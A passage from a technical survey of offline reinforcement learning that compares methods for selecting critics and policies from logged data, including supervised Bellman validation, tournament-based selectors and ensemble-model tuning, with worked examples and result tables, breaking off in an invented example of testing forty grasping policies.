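The Bellman error compares a critic with the average of its targets, but a log usually shows only one outcome for each state and action. *Supervised Bellman Validation* (SBV), the method proposed in the 2023 paper, estimates the average from similar states and actions. It puts 80% of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a validation set, and trains the candidate critics $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ on the training set. For each critic it then fits a second function, $b_m$, that predicts the critic's own targets:

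$$b_m = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}}\sum_{\text{train}} \Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_m(s',a') - f(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The critic's score is its mean squared distance from these predictions on the validation set, and SBV selects the critic with the lowest score:

$$\text{score}_m = \frac{1}{n_{\text{val}}}\sum_{\text{val}} \big(Q_m(s,a) - b_m(s,a)\big)^2$$

The slipping mug had targets of 0.72 and 0.18. A regression trained on many such mugs predicts 0.45. A critic that assigns 0.45 to closing the gripper has a squared error of 0 against that prediction, and one that assigns 0.55 has a squared error of 0.01. Their mean squared TD errors are 0.073 and 0.083, because noise in the targets adds 0.073 to each.

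The regression has settings too, but we can choose them by ordinary validation because every regression for a given critic has the same targets. FQE has no such check. SBV does need a regression that can represent the average target, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that nobody can estimate the Bellman error from a log without some assumption of this kind.

SBV simplifies BErMin, a method Farahmand and Szepesvári published in 2011. BErMin adds an upper bound on the regression's error to each score, so that a critic isn't selected merely because its regression was poor. This gives strong guarantees, but tight bounds are rarely available in practice. BErMin also needs separate data for training the critics and fitting the regressions, whereas SBV uses one training set for both. In a test with ten critics for the Atari game Seaquest, reusing the full training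 set gave more accurate regressions than using an independent set half its size.

ModBE, the method from *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compares classes of critic, such as smaller and larger networks. It runs FQI with one class and checks in each round how well another class fits the same targets. Sharing the targets avoids the noise problem, but the classes must be nested, with each containing the smaller ones.

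Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, changed what the regression predicts. Their method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), fits a function $h$ to the TD errors $\delta$ instead of the targets, and estimates the mean squared Bellman error as the average of

$$2h(s,a)\,\delta - h(s,a)^2.$$

On fresh data, this estimate averages $\epsilon^2 - (h-\epsilon)^2$ at each state and action, where $\epsilon$ is the true Bellman error. It equals $\epsilon^2$ if the regression $h$ is exact and is too low otherwise. For the critic that assigns 0.55 to the mug, $\epsilon$ is 0.10, so the estimate is 0.01 if $h$ is 0.10 but 0 if $h$ has learned nothing and predicts 0. The advantage is that a nearly correct critic has Bellman errors close to zero everywhere, which a small network can learn from little data. On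 two simple control tasks, each in a predictable and a random version, IBES needed less data than SBV to choose well, but they did equally well with plentiful data.

### Results in healthcare and Atari

The 2023 paper compared SBV with squared TD error, weighted importance sampling and FQE on the simulated bicycle and mobile-health tasks. Only SBV did well on both. Squared TD error did well only on the bicycle task, and importance sampling only on the health task. On the bicycle task, a non-zero reward usually comes only after nearly 100 steps, and importance sampling estimated a return of zero for almost every policy.

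FQE's results depended heavily on the algorithm used for its regressions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three bicycle policies it ranked highest averaged 0.239 with one choice and 0.878 with another. On the health task, the corresponding figures were 0 and 0.984. In three of these four cases, the policy FQE ranked first had been trained with the same algorithm and settings that FQE used.

The Atari experiments used four games with three logs per game. Each log had 10 million training transitions and 2.5 million validation transitions. The researchers trained a shallow and a deep DQN on each log and saved 50 checkpoints of each network, which gave 100 critics per log. In Pong, they evaluated only the shallow ones. The table shows the average return of the five policies that each method ranked highest, scaled so that 0% is the average return of the five worst policies and 100% is that of the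 five best.

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

SBV also worked for deciding when to stop training. On every log, stopping where SBV's score was best did at least as well as training to the end, which was not true of squared TD error or importance sampling.

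The comparison with FQE is less reliable. The experiments tested FQE on only one log per game because it takes so much computation. FQE also used DQN's original shallow network, while SBV's regressions used a modern, deeper one. FQE usually ranked critics with shallow networks above those with deep ones, although the best policies for Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest came from the deep network. FQE might have done better with a deeper network.

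### What predicted success

SBV needs at least one candidate with a low Bellman error. The shallow Atari critics had high errors at every checkpoint, and when they were the only candidates, SBV chose policies much worse than the best among them. The deep critics reached low errors with early stopping. In the paper's small noise experiment, choosing by Bellman error also worked only when the candidates included low-error critics.

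Trying many training settings is one way to get such critics, but each extra candidate needs another regression. The researchers found a way that needs less computation on one Seaquest log. They used four network designs both to train policies and to predict a critic's targets.

| Network design | Validation error as a regression | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | 0.097 | 7,169 |
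| IMPALA-deep | 0.089 | 8,691 |
| Moderately deep | 0.079 | 18,337 |
| Deepest | 0.065 | 22,573 |

The network designs that predicted targets better also produced better policies, so ordinary validation can help choose a network before policy training starts. The evidence comes from one log and four designs, and the researchers used the game to decide when to stop training each policy.

SBV is also largely limited to discrete actions. Computing its targets requires finding the highest Q-value in the next state, which is easy with a few joystick positions but hard with continuous gripper movements. Algorithms for continuous actions usually train a critic for their current policy rather than the best possible one, so even a critic that evaluates that policy perfectly could have a large error under SBV.

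### How much of the objection remains

SBV removes the variance term, but Fujimoto and colleagues had already avoided that problem by using deterministic simulators, so a better regression would not have changed their results. Their arguments about cancelling errors and gaps in the logged data apply to the exact Bellman error, so they would hold even if SBV estimated it perfectly.

The 2023 paper addresses cancellation with the two bounds described earlier, which help only if some critic has a sufficiently low Bellman error. It does not address gaps in the logged data, because the bounds assume there are none.

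The two sets of experiments are compatible because their setups differed. Fujimoto and colleagues measured value error for a fixed policy, on logs gathered by a noisy version of that policy, and the mismatch between Bellman error and value error was clearest across critics trained by different methods. The Atari candidates all came from DQN and were judged by the return of their greedy policies. The Atari logs recorded an agent at many stages of its training, so they contained a wide range of behaviour. Under those conditions the Bellman error was informative, though the scores for Asterix and Seaquest were well short of perfect.

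### Comparing critics in pairs

SBV needs a regression for each critic, which pairwise methods avoid by using the candidate critics to test one another. Xie and Jiang introduced the idea in 2021 with Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), and *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied it to choosing policies.

BVFT groups the logged transitions using two critics, $Q_i$ and $Q_j$. Two transitions share a group if $Q_i$ gives them nearly the same value and $Q_j$ does too. If one of the critics is correct, the true value is nearly constant within each group. BVFT then averages a critic's targets within each group, which removes much of the noise, and measures how far the critic's values are from these averages. A critic's final score is its largest error across all pairings with other critics, and BVFT selects the critic with the lowest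 score.

BVFT requires choosing how finely to divide the values. If returns lie between 0 and 1, steps of 0.1 give up to 100 groups, and steps of 0.01 give up to 10,000. With very fine steps, each group may contain a single transition, which leaves nothing to average, and the score becomes squared TD error. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues saw this in their simple control tasks, where BVFT and squared TD error performed almost identically. In theory, BVFT also needs about sixteen times as many transitions to halve its error.

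### Multiplying instead of squaring

In 2025, Liu and colleagues replaced the groups with a simpler test. For the true Q-function, the TD errors at any state and action average to zero, even after they are multiplied by any function of the state and action. Because the test doesn't square the errors, random outcomes add no bias, and one next state per transition is enough.

Their method, *LSTD-Tournament*, uses the candidates themselves as the multipliers. It derives from least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), which looks for a weighted sum of given functions whose TD error is uncorrelated with each of them. If those functions are $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ and one of them is correct, the right weights are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. The method checks how badly each choice fails, and extends the check to all $m$ candidates. The score of critic $i$ is

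$$\max_{j}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} Q_j(s_t,a_t)\,\big(Q_i(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma Q_i(s'_t,\pi(s'_t))\big)\right|.$$

The term in brackets is critic $i$'s TD error, and the method selects the critic with the lowest score. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, compared with sixteen times as much for BVFT.

The earlier two-step episode, in which the good state gives a reward of 10 and the bad state gives 0, can also illustrate a tournament. In this example, the log contains one episode with the good state and one with the bad state, and there is no discounting.

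| Logged transition | True values: value / TD error | Flattened critic: value / TD error | Constant critic: value / TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to good state | 5 / −5 | 5 / −2.5 | 5 / 0 |
| Start to bad state | 5 / 5 | 5 / 2.5 | 5 / 0 |
| Good state to end | 10 / 0 | 7.5 / −2.5 | 5 / −5 |
| Bad state to end | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 5 / 5 |

To test the flattened critic against the true values, we multiply its four TD errors by 5, 5, 10 and 0. The products are −12.5, 12.5, −25 and 0, which average −6.25. The calculation is the same for the other pairs, and the next table gives the absolute averages.

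| Critic being tested | Multiplied by true values | Multiplied by flattened critic | Multiplied by constant critic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattened critic | 6.25 | 3.125 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Constant critic | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 12.5 |

The tournament selects the true values, whereas squared TD error selected the flattened critic. The tournament's result depends heavily on the multipliers. Multiplying by a constant only tests whether the errors cancel over the whole log, and they do for all three critics, which is why that column is all zeros.

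The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament assumes that the true Q-function is one of the candidates. It also weakens when two candidates are nearly proportional to each other, as critics from similar hyperparameter settings may be. The error bound is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how well the logged data separate the true Q-function from the closest other candidate. With returns between 0 and 1, ten candidates, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a million transitions, the bound is about 0.65 at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues' experiments used a variant that multiplies the temporal-difference error by $Q_i$ and by the differences $Q_i - Q_j$, each divided by its standard deviation in the validation data.

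### Better multipliers

Miyaguchi (2026), in *Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, searches for the multiplier that exposes a critic's errors most clearly. The Duality-based Residual Estimator (DRE) scores a critic by

$$\sup_f \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(s,a)\,\epsilon(s,a)\big]}{\max\Big(1,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f(s,a)^2]}\Big)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the critic's Bellman error. In the numerator, the TD error can stand in for $\epsilon$ because the two have the same average. The best multiplier is proportional to the Bellman error itself, and the score then equals the root-mean-square Bellman error. The 1 in the denominator stops the estimate from becoming unstable when $f$ is very small. Finding $f$ is a standard learning problem, so held-out data can choose its settings. DRE's error shrinks with more data as fast as LSTD-Tournament's, but since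 it estimates the Bellman error, cancellation between steps can still mislead it. Miyaguchi's proof-of-concept test used FrozenLake, a small grid game, where DRE's choice followed the best candidate for three target policies.

*Pairwise Bellman validation* (PBV), which van der Laan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, multiplies by differences between critics. Ideally, the multiplier would be the value error $\Delta$, because the average product is then

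$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s,a)\,\big(\Delta(s,a) - \gamma\Delta(s',a')\big)\big].$$

This partly counteracts cancellation. The two critics that Fujimoto and colleagues compared at a discount of 0.99 have value errors of the same size, but one is too high by 1 everywhere and the other is too high or too low by 1 at random. Their mean squared Bellman errors are 0.0001 and about 2, a ratio of nearly 20,000. With the ideal multiplier, their scores are 0.01 and 1, so the constant error is still harder to detect, but the ratio falls to 100.

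Nobody knows $\Delta$, but if candidate $j$ is correct, $Q_i - Q_j$ equals it exactly. PBV therefore tries every opponent and keeps the worst result:

$$\max_j \left\{\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (Q_i - Q_j)\,\delta_i\right| - \frac{1}{4}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (Q_i - Q_j)(\delta_i - \delta_j)\right|\right\}$$

Here $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the two critics' TD errors on the same transition. The second term matters when no candidate is exactly right. Without it, a very wrong opponent would inflate a good critic's score by making $Q_i - Q_j$ large. Doubling the difference doubles the first term but quadruples the second, which limits this inflation. PBV also includes a critic that outputs zero everywhere as an opponent, though it can never win.

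In the two-step example, the flattened critic differs from the true values by −2.5 in the good state and 2.5 in the bad one. Multiplying these differences by the critic's TD errors gives an average of 3.125, and subtracting the penalty of 0.78 leaves 2.34, which is the flattened critic's worst result. The constant critic scores 9.38 and the true values score 0, so PBV also selects the true values.

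The method can still fail when the log is missing transitions. In the two-state example of Fujimoto and colleagues, the log contained only the step from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and one critic was wrong by 9 in the first state and by 10 in the second. At a discount of 0.9, even the ideal product is 9 × (9 − 0.9 × 10) = 0. PBV's guarantee therefore assumes that such products stay well above zero whenever a critic differs from the best candidate. This assumption holds if the log comes from the policy under evaluation, but may fail otherwise. A weighted version drops the assumption but needs accurate estimates of how often the policy visits each logged state and action.

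### The 2026 comparison

The tests by van der Laan and colleagues, in which squared TD error came last, also compared the tournament methods with one another. The main Hopper tests and the poor-coverage tests had 15 candidates per case, derived from simulators with altered gravity or noise. A larger set of tests combined policies from the benchmark by Fu and colleagues with standard logs for four simulated robots, with 60 candidates per case, all trained with FQE. The table gives the average error in the selected critic's estimate of a policy's return. Hopper errors are in the task's own units, and the others are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies.

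| Selector | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | Four robots, standard logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| PBV with visit weights | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

On the main Hopper tests, PBV's error was almost three quarters lower than that of squared TD error. PBV beat the plain LSTD-Tournament by 0.69 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.15). On the four robots, the tournament methods performed almost equally well.

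An average error of 0.6 is very large. Always guessing the midpoint between the best and worst returns could never be wrong by more than 0.5, although someone working offline would not know where that midpoint was. Using sixteen times as much validation data barely changed the results, which went from 0.599 to 0.601 for PBV and from 0.733 to 0.744 for squared TD error.

Better coverage made a much larger difference. When van der Laan and colleagues collected new logs in which about one episode in eleven came from the policy under evaluation, PBV's error on the four robots fell to 0.091. They also retrained the candidate critics on these logs, so the improvement reflects better critics as well as better selection. On the standard logs, many lists may have contained no accurate critic for any selector to choose.

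Squared TD error could pick a badly wrong critic even when the logs had good coverage. On similar new logs for Hopper, with FQE candidates, the critics it picked had an average error of 99, compared with between 13 and 17 for the other selectors.

### The best critic or the best policy

PBV and LSTD-Tournament choose among several critics that all estimate the value of a single policy. Liu and colleagues call this the secondary task and choosing a policy the primary one. Someone with 20 grasping policies and ten FQE settings would fit 200 critics, run 20 tournaments, one per policy, and then compare the returns estimated by the 20 winning critics.

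A tournament's score doesn't show which policy is better, since a bad policy can have a perfect critic. In the two-step example, all three critics give the start state its correct value of 5, so choosing the wrong one would not change the estimated return. The errors in the table above are not ranking errors, but errors of that size can easily put policies in the wrong order when they vary between policies.

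SBV and IBES choose a policy directly. They treat every candidate critic as an estimate of $Q^*$, the Q-function of the best possible policy, and keep the greedy policy of the critic with the lowest error. This takes one comparison instead of 20 tournaments. However, they can reject a good policy because its critic estimates $Q^*$ poorly, which is likely when the training algorithm deliberately lowers Q-values, as conservative Q-learning does.

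### How hard selection is

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is no easier than estimating every policy's return. To estimate a policy's return using a selection method, we add a new starting state with two actions. One ends the episode with a known reward $r$, and the other enters the original task, where the policy takes over. A selection method that works on every task must identify the better action, which shows whether the policy's return is above or below $r$. If returns lie between 0 and 1, we can find the return to within 0.01 with seven such comparisons, each time setting $r$ to the midpoint of the remaining range.

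Known limits on evaluation then apply to selection. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, some tasks require a number of episodes that grows as $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate. For two actions, twenty steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 52 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Particular cases can be much easier. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even if their returns are hard to estimate.

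Choosing by Bellman error can get by with less data under two conditions. The log has to cover what the candidate policies and the best possible policy would do, and some candidate has to have a Bellman error close to zero. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often any of these policies visits a state and action and how often the log does. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ be the lowest mean squared Bellman error on the list, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ the error from estimating it. Then the chosen policy loses at most

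$$2H\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

More data reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ but not $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$. With twenty steps and $C = 10$, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a root-mean-square Bellman error below about 0.0008. FQE's conditions are weaker because it needs neither a near-optimal critic nor coverage of the best possible policy. Selecting by Bellman error is more efficient when outcomes are predictable, since TD errors then equal Bellman errors and no regression is necessary, or when the Bellman errors follow a simple pattern.

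The results on the control tasks fit this theory. FQE had low regret when the log covered all the candidates. IBES improved when the log also included episodes from a near-optimal policy, and it often beat FQE when data was scarce. FQE sometimes greatly overestimated one policy, while IBES sometimes selected a mediocre policy whose critic had a low Bellman error. Using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to choose among them worked more consistently than either method alone.

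Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues trained policies for the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest with conservative Q-learning, using half of a log of one million transitions for training and the other half for selection. None of FQE, IBES or their combination consistently beat a random choice. In Breakout, IBES tended to pick critics from early in training, probably because their Q-values were still small and small values produce small Bellman errors.

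SBV had done well on the same two games, but with 25 times as much data for selection and with deep DQN critics that had low Bellman errors. The penalty in conservative Q-learning pushes critics away from satisfying the Bellman equation, so the later study may have included no critic with a low Bellman error. No experiment has yet tested whether the amount of data or the set of candidates explains the different results.

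## How are offline-trained policies chosen in practice?

Many researchers avoid the selection problem by running their candidate policies in a simulator and keeping the settings that produce the highest returns. The policies still learn only from logged data, but the choice among them relies on true returns, which someone working offline would not have.

### Tuning on returns that a user would not have

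Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that existing offline methods rely on undocumented online interactions for tuning, which makes it hard to count how many papers do this. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already written in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* that most approaches either tune in the real environment, which they call unrealistic, or rely on learned Q-values, with mixed success.

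The bus-holding study *From Observation to Intervention* gives an unusually open account of its tuning. The researchers first tuned an online version of their method over a grid of 576 combinations of settings, scoring each by its return in a simulator. They reused the best settings for the offline version and chose its one additional setting by simulated return too. They describe this practice as common in the offline literature.

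A paper that tunes this way reports the best of many policies, whereas a hospital or a robotics team may be able to try only one or two. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, a 2021 workshop paper, proposed reporting the return to expect for each number of real trials. Sort the true returns of $N$ trained policies from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_N$. If someone tests $b$ of them at random and keeps the best, the expected return is

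$$\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that policy $i$ is the best of the $b$ draws. For the five invented grasping policies in the first section, with success rates from 0.30 to 0.80, the best policy drawn has an average success rate of 0.55 with one draw, 0.65 with two and 0.71 with three. A paper that tuned on true returns would report 0.80. The formula gives slightly low values because it allows the same policy to be drawn twice. Testing three different policies would give about 0.75.

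Tuning on true returns also distorts comparisons between algorithms, because algorithms that are sensitive to their settings gain more from tuning. In one of Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's comparisons, a user would have needed to test about seven policies trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL) to find one better than plain behaviour cloning.

### Spending a few real trials

A team that can run a few real trials can rank its candidate policies offline, test the top $k$ and keep the best. Regret@k describes this situation. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared four ways of choosing which policies to test: at random, by average TD error, by FQE's initial-state value, and by how closely a policy's actions matched the logged ones. Their tasks were simulated stock trading, energy management in buildings, and an industrial control problem.

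With budgets of up to ten trials, the four methods were mostly hard to tell apart, so random choice did about as well as FQE. On averages alone, matching the logged actions gave better policies more often than the other methods did, but Kurenkov and Kolesnikov do not trust that comparison because the results varied so much. They used three random seeds and calculated TD error as the same signed average that Paine and colleagues printed. Conditions were also hard for value-based methods because the behaviour policies had no added randomness and the search varied both the discount factor and CQL's penalty.

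Random choice can be a strong baseline. On average, the best of $k$ random picks from a large set beats a fraction $k/(k+1)$ of the candidates, which is half with one trial, three quarters with three, and 91% with ten. A good ranking therefore helps most when few trials are possible.

Evaluators can give some policies more trials than others. *Active offline policy selection* starts from the offline estimates and uses each result to decide which policy to run next. Suppose FQE estimates a policy's success rate at 0.60, and such estimates are typically off by 0.15. The policy then succeeds in 10 of 25 real grasps, a rate of 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.10. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives a combined estimate of 0.46. An untested policy with an offline estimate of 0.55 now looks better, so it gets the next grasps. Many such methods add a bonus for uncertainty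 so that they don't abandon a policy after a few unlucky attempts.

The weak point is the 0.15 assumed for FQE's error, because the team cannot tell from the log how large that error usually is. If the assumed error is too small, the team will keep testing an overrated policy even after many poor results.

### Repeating the split

With a small log, the ranking can depend on which episodes end up in the validation set. Suppose only two of 200 logged episodes succeed, and a team randomly splits the log into equal halves. Both successes fall in the same half about 50% of the time. When they do, either the training set has no successes for the policies to learn from, or the validation set has none to help the team recognise a good policy.

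Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues proposed a procedure called Split-Select-Retrain in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022). It randomly divides the episodes into two halves, trains every combination of algorithm and hyperparameters on one half, and scores the policies on the other half with FQE or weighted importance sampling. After several random splits, it averages each combination's scores and retrains the best one on the whole log. In the example above, the chance that five splits all put both successes in the same half is only 3%.

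The table compares it with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the log into five parts and uses each in turn for validation. Higher values are better in every row.

| Task | Log | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot transport | 200 demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper, mixed-quality log | 200,000 samples | 2,530 | 3,481 | 3,658 | 3,658 |
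| Sepsis, fully observed | 200 patients | −20.3 | −13.0 | −7.9 | −1.9 |
| Sepsis, partly observed | 1,000 patients | −1.9 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In cross-validation, each validation set contains only a fifth of the episodes, which is a bigger problem for importance sampling than for ordinary accuracy. In the extreme case of a single validation episode, weighted importance sampling gives every policy the same estimate, which is that episode's return.

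The partly observed sepsis task had 540 combinations, so five splits required 2,700 training runs. The benefit of repeated splits shrank as the log grew from 200 to 1,000 and then 5,000 patients, but they still did better at 5,000. Retraining on the full log mattered most when data was scarce.

Averaging over splits does not remove the evaluator's bias, so if FQE overrates one algorithm's policies each time, the procedure will still choose that algorithm. The final policy also goes unevaluated. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure gives no accurate estimate of this policy's return, because the policy has trained on all the data.

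### Predicting returns with an ensemble of models

Fellows and colleagues replace FQE with a set of learned simulators. Their method, SOReL, trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and reward, trains a policy across all of them, and uses the policy's median simulated return to estimate its true return. The spread of the simulated returns indicates how uncertain that estimate is.

The models have settings of their own, which SOReL chooses with a quantity called the *posterior information loss*. It measures how far the models' predictions are from what really happens. For models that predict normal distributions, it splits into two parts:

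$$\text{information loss} = \text{error of the average prediction} + \text{disagreement between models}$$

SOReL looks for settings that make the sum of the ensemble's prediction error and disagreement small while keeping the two about equal. If every model predicts that a mug will slide two centimetres and it slides five, the disagreement is zero but the error is large, so the ensemble's spread of returns would be misleadingly narrow. After fixing the settings, SOReL chooses the policy hyperparameters with the highest predicted return.

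A theorem links the loss in return to the information loss $\mathcal{I}^{\pi}$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le 2R_{\max}\,\sup_{\pi'}\sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{I}^{\pi'}}{1-\gamma}\right)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the best policy for the ensemble and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. At a discount of 0.99, the right side falls below $R_{\max}$ only when the information loss is under about 0.003, so the theorem is more useful as a reason for the metric than as a guarantee. The theorem also uses the information loss over the states that policies visit, whereas the practical estimate averages prediction errors over the logged data. The estimate can therefore be misleading where the logged data has gaps, though Fellows and colleagues expect the models to disagree more there.

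SOReL was tested on logs its developers had collected to cover a wide range of behaviour. On HalfCheetah its estimates were off by 120 on average, compared with 470 for FQE, and on Hopper by 70, compared with 550. The HalfCheetah figure leaves out the small logs for which the two parts of the information loss were out of balance. A user could see that imbalance offline and know not to trust the estimate.

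A companion method, TOReL, uses the same ensemble to tune other offline algorithms, using predicted return only to rank their settings. Predicted return had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true return on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. Fellows and colleagues also tested established estimators on ten of these tasks. TOReL achieved a strong, significant correlation on six of the ten, FQE on four, and the others on one or none. On every dataset compared, the settings chosen with TOReL produced returns at least as high as those chosen with any of the other estimators. These results have no error bars because the roughly 2,000 experiments required too much compute to repeat.

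Fellows and colleagues also measured how much real interaction an adaptive online tuner needed to match TOReL. The tuner needed between 5,000 and 36,000 samples on four datasets, and on a fifth it did not match TOReL within its budget. If a sample is one time step, the 16,000 samples for HalfCheetah are only sixteen full-length episodes. Collecting that much data would be a serious burden in a hospital but a modest one for many robots.

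### What training curves can still show

Comparing checkpoints within one run avoids many of the problems of comparing different runs, because the discount, penalty and network stay the same. In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) base a set of rules for CQL on such comparisons. They track the critic's average value for the logged actions. If it rises and then falls, they call the run overfitted and keep the checkpoint at the peak, or sometimes the next one.

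CQL's penalty explains the fall. It lowers the values of the policy's own actions, and bootstrapping gradually carries those lower values back to the logged actions. The logged actions eventually have the highest values, so the policy drifts back towards imitating the log.

If the average Q-value does not fall but the TD error or the penalty term stays large, the run may be underfitted. One can check by training again with a more expressive network and seeing whether the errors shrink. One can also multiply the TD error by the number of steps in the task to estimate the error in the policy's value. In a simulated 30-step task, TD errors of 1 to 2 implied value errors of 30 to 60, although the values of any two policies could differ by at most 30.

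Kumar and colleagues used both diagnoses on real robots. On one arm, CQL's standard settings failed all 12 attempts at putting a lid on a pot and all 12 at opening a drawer. The curves indicated underfitting, and a deeper policy network succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer. On another arm, the average Q-value peaked early in a pick-and-place task. The checkpoint just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts, while three later ones succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. With nine attempts each, a lead of 7 to 4 or more would arise by chance about one time in six between equally good policies, but the 7 to 2 lead over the last checkpoint is harder to attribute to chance.

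Held-out TD error can also be informative within narrow limits. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied why agents often get worse when they make many training updates per new transition. They replayed the same logged data to agents that made 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per transition, and used several metrics to pick the best of the four. A metric that always picked the best agent would have an average rank of 1, and random choice would average 2.5.

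| Metric used to choose | One swimming task | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Bias of the Q-values against true returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Gap between Q-values of the policy's and logged actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Held-out TD error was clearly the best metric on the swimming task, but its lead across seven tasks was small compared with the standard errors of about 0.05. It detected overfitting among critics trained with the same algorithm on the same logged data, as the rising held-out error did in the grasping experiments.

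Agents' TD errors must be compared on shared data. Li and colleagues point out that an agent that collects its own data and makes no progress sees only small rewards, which keep its TD error low, so comparing agents on their own data would tend to select the worst one. In their online selection method, all the agents learned from a common store of experience. The method usually matched the best individual setting, but it failed on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. The logs in their experiments came from a learning agent's whole training run, so the results may not carry over to logs that cover a narrower range of behavior.

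Another rule prefers runs whose Q-values are low and stable rather than high. This suits algorithms such as RAMBO, from Rigter's 2022 thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. RAMBO learns a model of the environment and trains it adversarially to predict bad outcomes for actions missing from the log. If this works, Q-values should settle at a moderate level, so values that keep climbing suggest that the policy is exploiting the model's mistakes. But a robot policy that never closes its gripper would also have low, stable Q-values. The rule is therefore useful for discarding runs that have gone wrong, but another measure is needed to rank the rest.

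### A critic that was too low but still useful

*From Observation to Intervention* also tested whether policies could be chosen with the training critic instead of the simulator. The researchers trained policies with many different settings on one log of uncontrolled bus journeys, and ran each policy for 100 simulated morning peaks. Every critic underestimated its policy's return. The researchers suggest that uncontrolled buses mostly produce low rewards, so the critics learned to predict low returns.

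The rank correlation between critic value and true return was nevertheless 0.67. One of the five policies with the highest critic values kept the standard deviation of the gaps between buses to 98 seconds, with an average hold of 28 seconds. The best policy overall achieved 96 seconds with the same hold. Four of the five policies with the highest critic values gave more regular service than the online-trained method for the same holding time.

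These results are a reason not to reject Q-values outright, but they come from an easy case. The policies fell into two clusters, one of which had learned almost nothing useful, and the difference between the clusters explains at least part of the correlation. Of the five shortlisted policies, the one listed first had the least regular gaps between buses, with a standard deviation of 125 seconds, although it also held buses for the shortest time. The critic was good enough to produce a shortlist of five but less convincing as a way to choose a single policy.

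### Forty candidates and three trials

As a made-up example, suppose a team has 40 grasping policies, each trained with behavior cloning, CQL or an algorithm that doesn't keep the policy close to the logged actions. The team can run only three trials of 100 grasps each. The existing controller succeeded in 60% of its many logged attempts. If the team wants to retrain any policy on the full log, it has to do so before the trials, because retraining produces a different policy that the trials would not have tested.

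The team first looks at the training curves. It drops six runs whose Q-values never stop growing, and for CQL runs that overfitted, it keeps the checkpoint at the peak of the curve. The curves can show that training went wrong, but not that the other 34 policies are good. One of the six discarded policies may also have been good even though its Q-values kept growing.

Next, the team runs FQE on all 34 policies with the same network and reward. Attempts last at most twenty steps, so the team can run twenty rounds without discounting and read the estimates as success rates. It then repeats the evaluation with a different network. If the two rankings largely agree, the order depends little on the choice of network. Both rankings can still be wrong about movements missing from the log.

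For the trials, the team takes the policy with the highest estimate, the highest-ranked policy from a different algorithm, and the best cloned policy. It includes a different algorithm because near-identical policies would probably share the same overestimate, and a cloned policy because it is unlikely to do much worse than the existing controller. If the offline ranking were worthless, this would be like testing three at random. The best of three random picks from 40 policies ranks about tenth on average, and the three have a 7.5% chance of including the best policy.

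| Policy | FQE estimate | Successes in 100 grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate, no tie to the log | 0.91 | 61 |
| Highest estimate from CQL | 0.84 | 74 |
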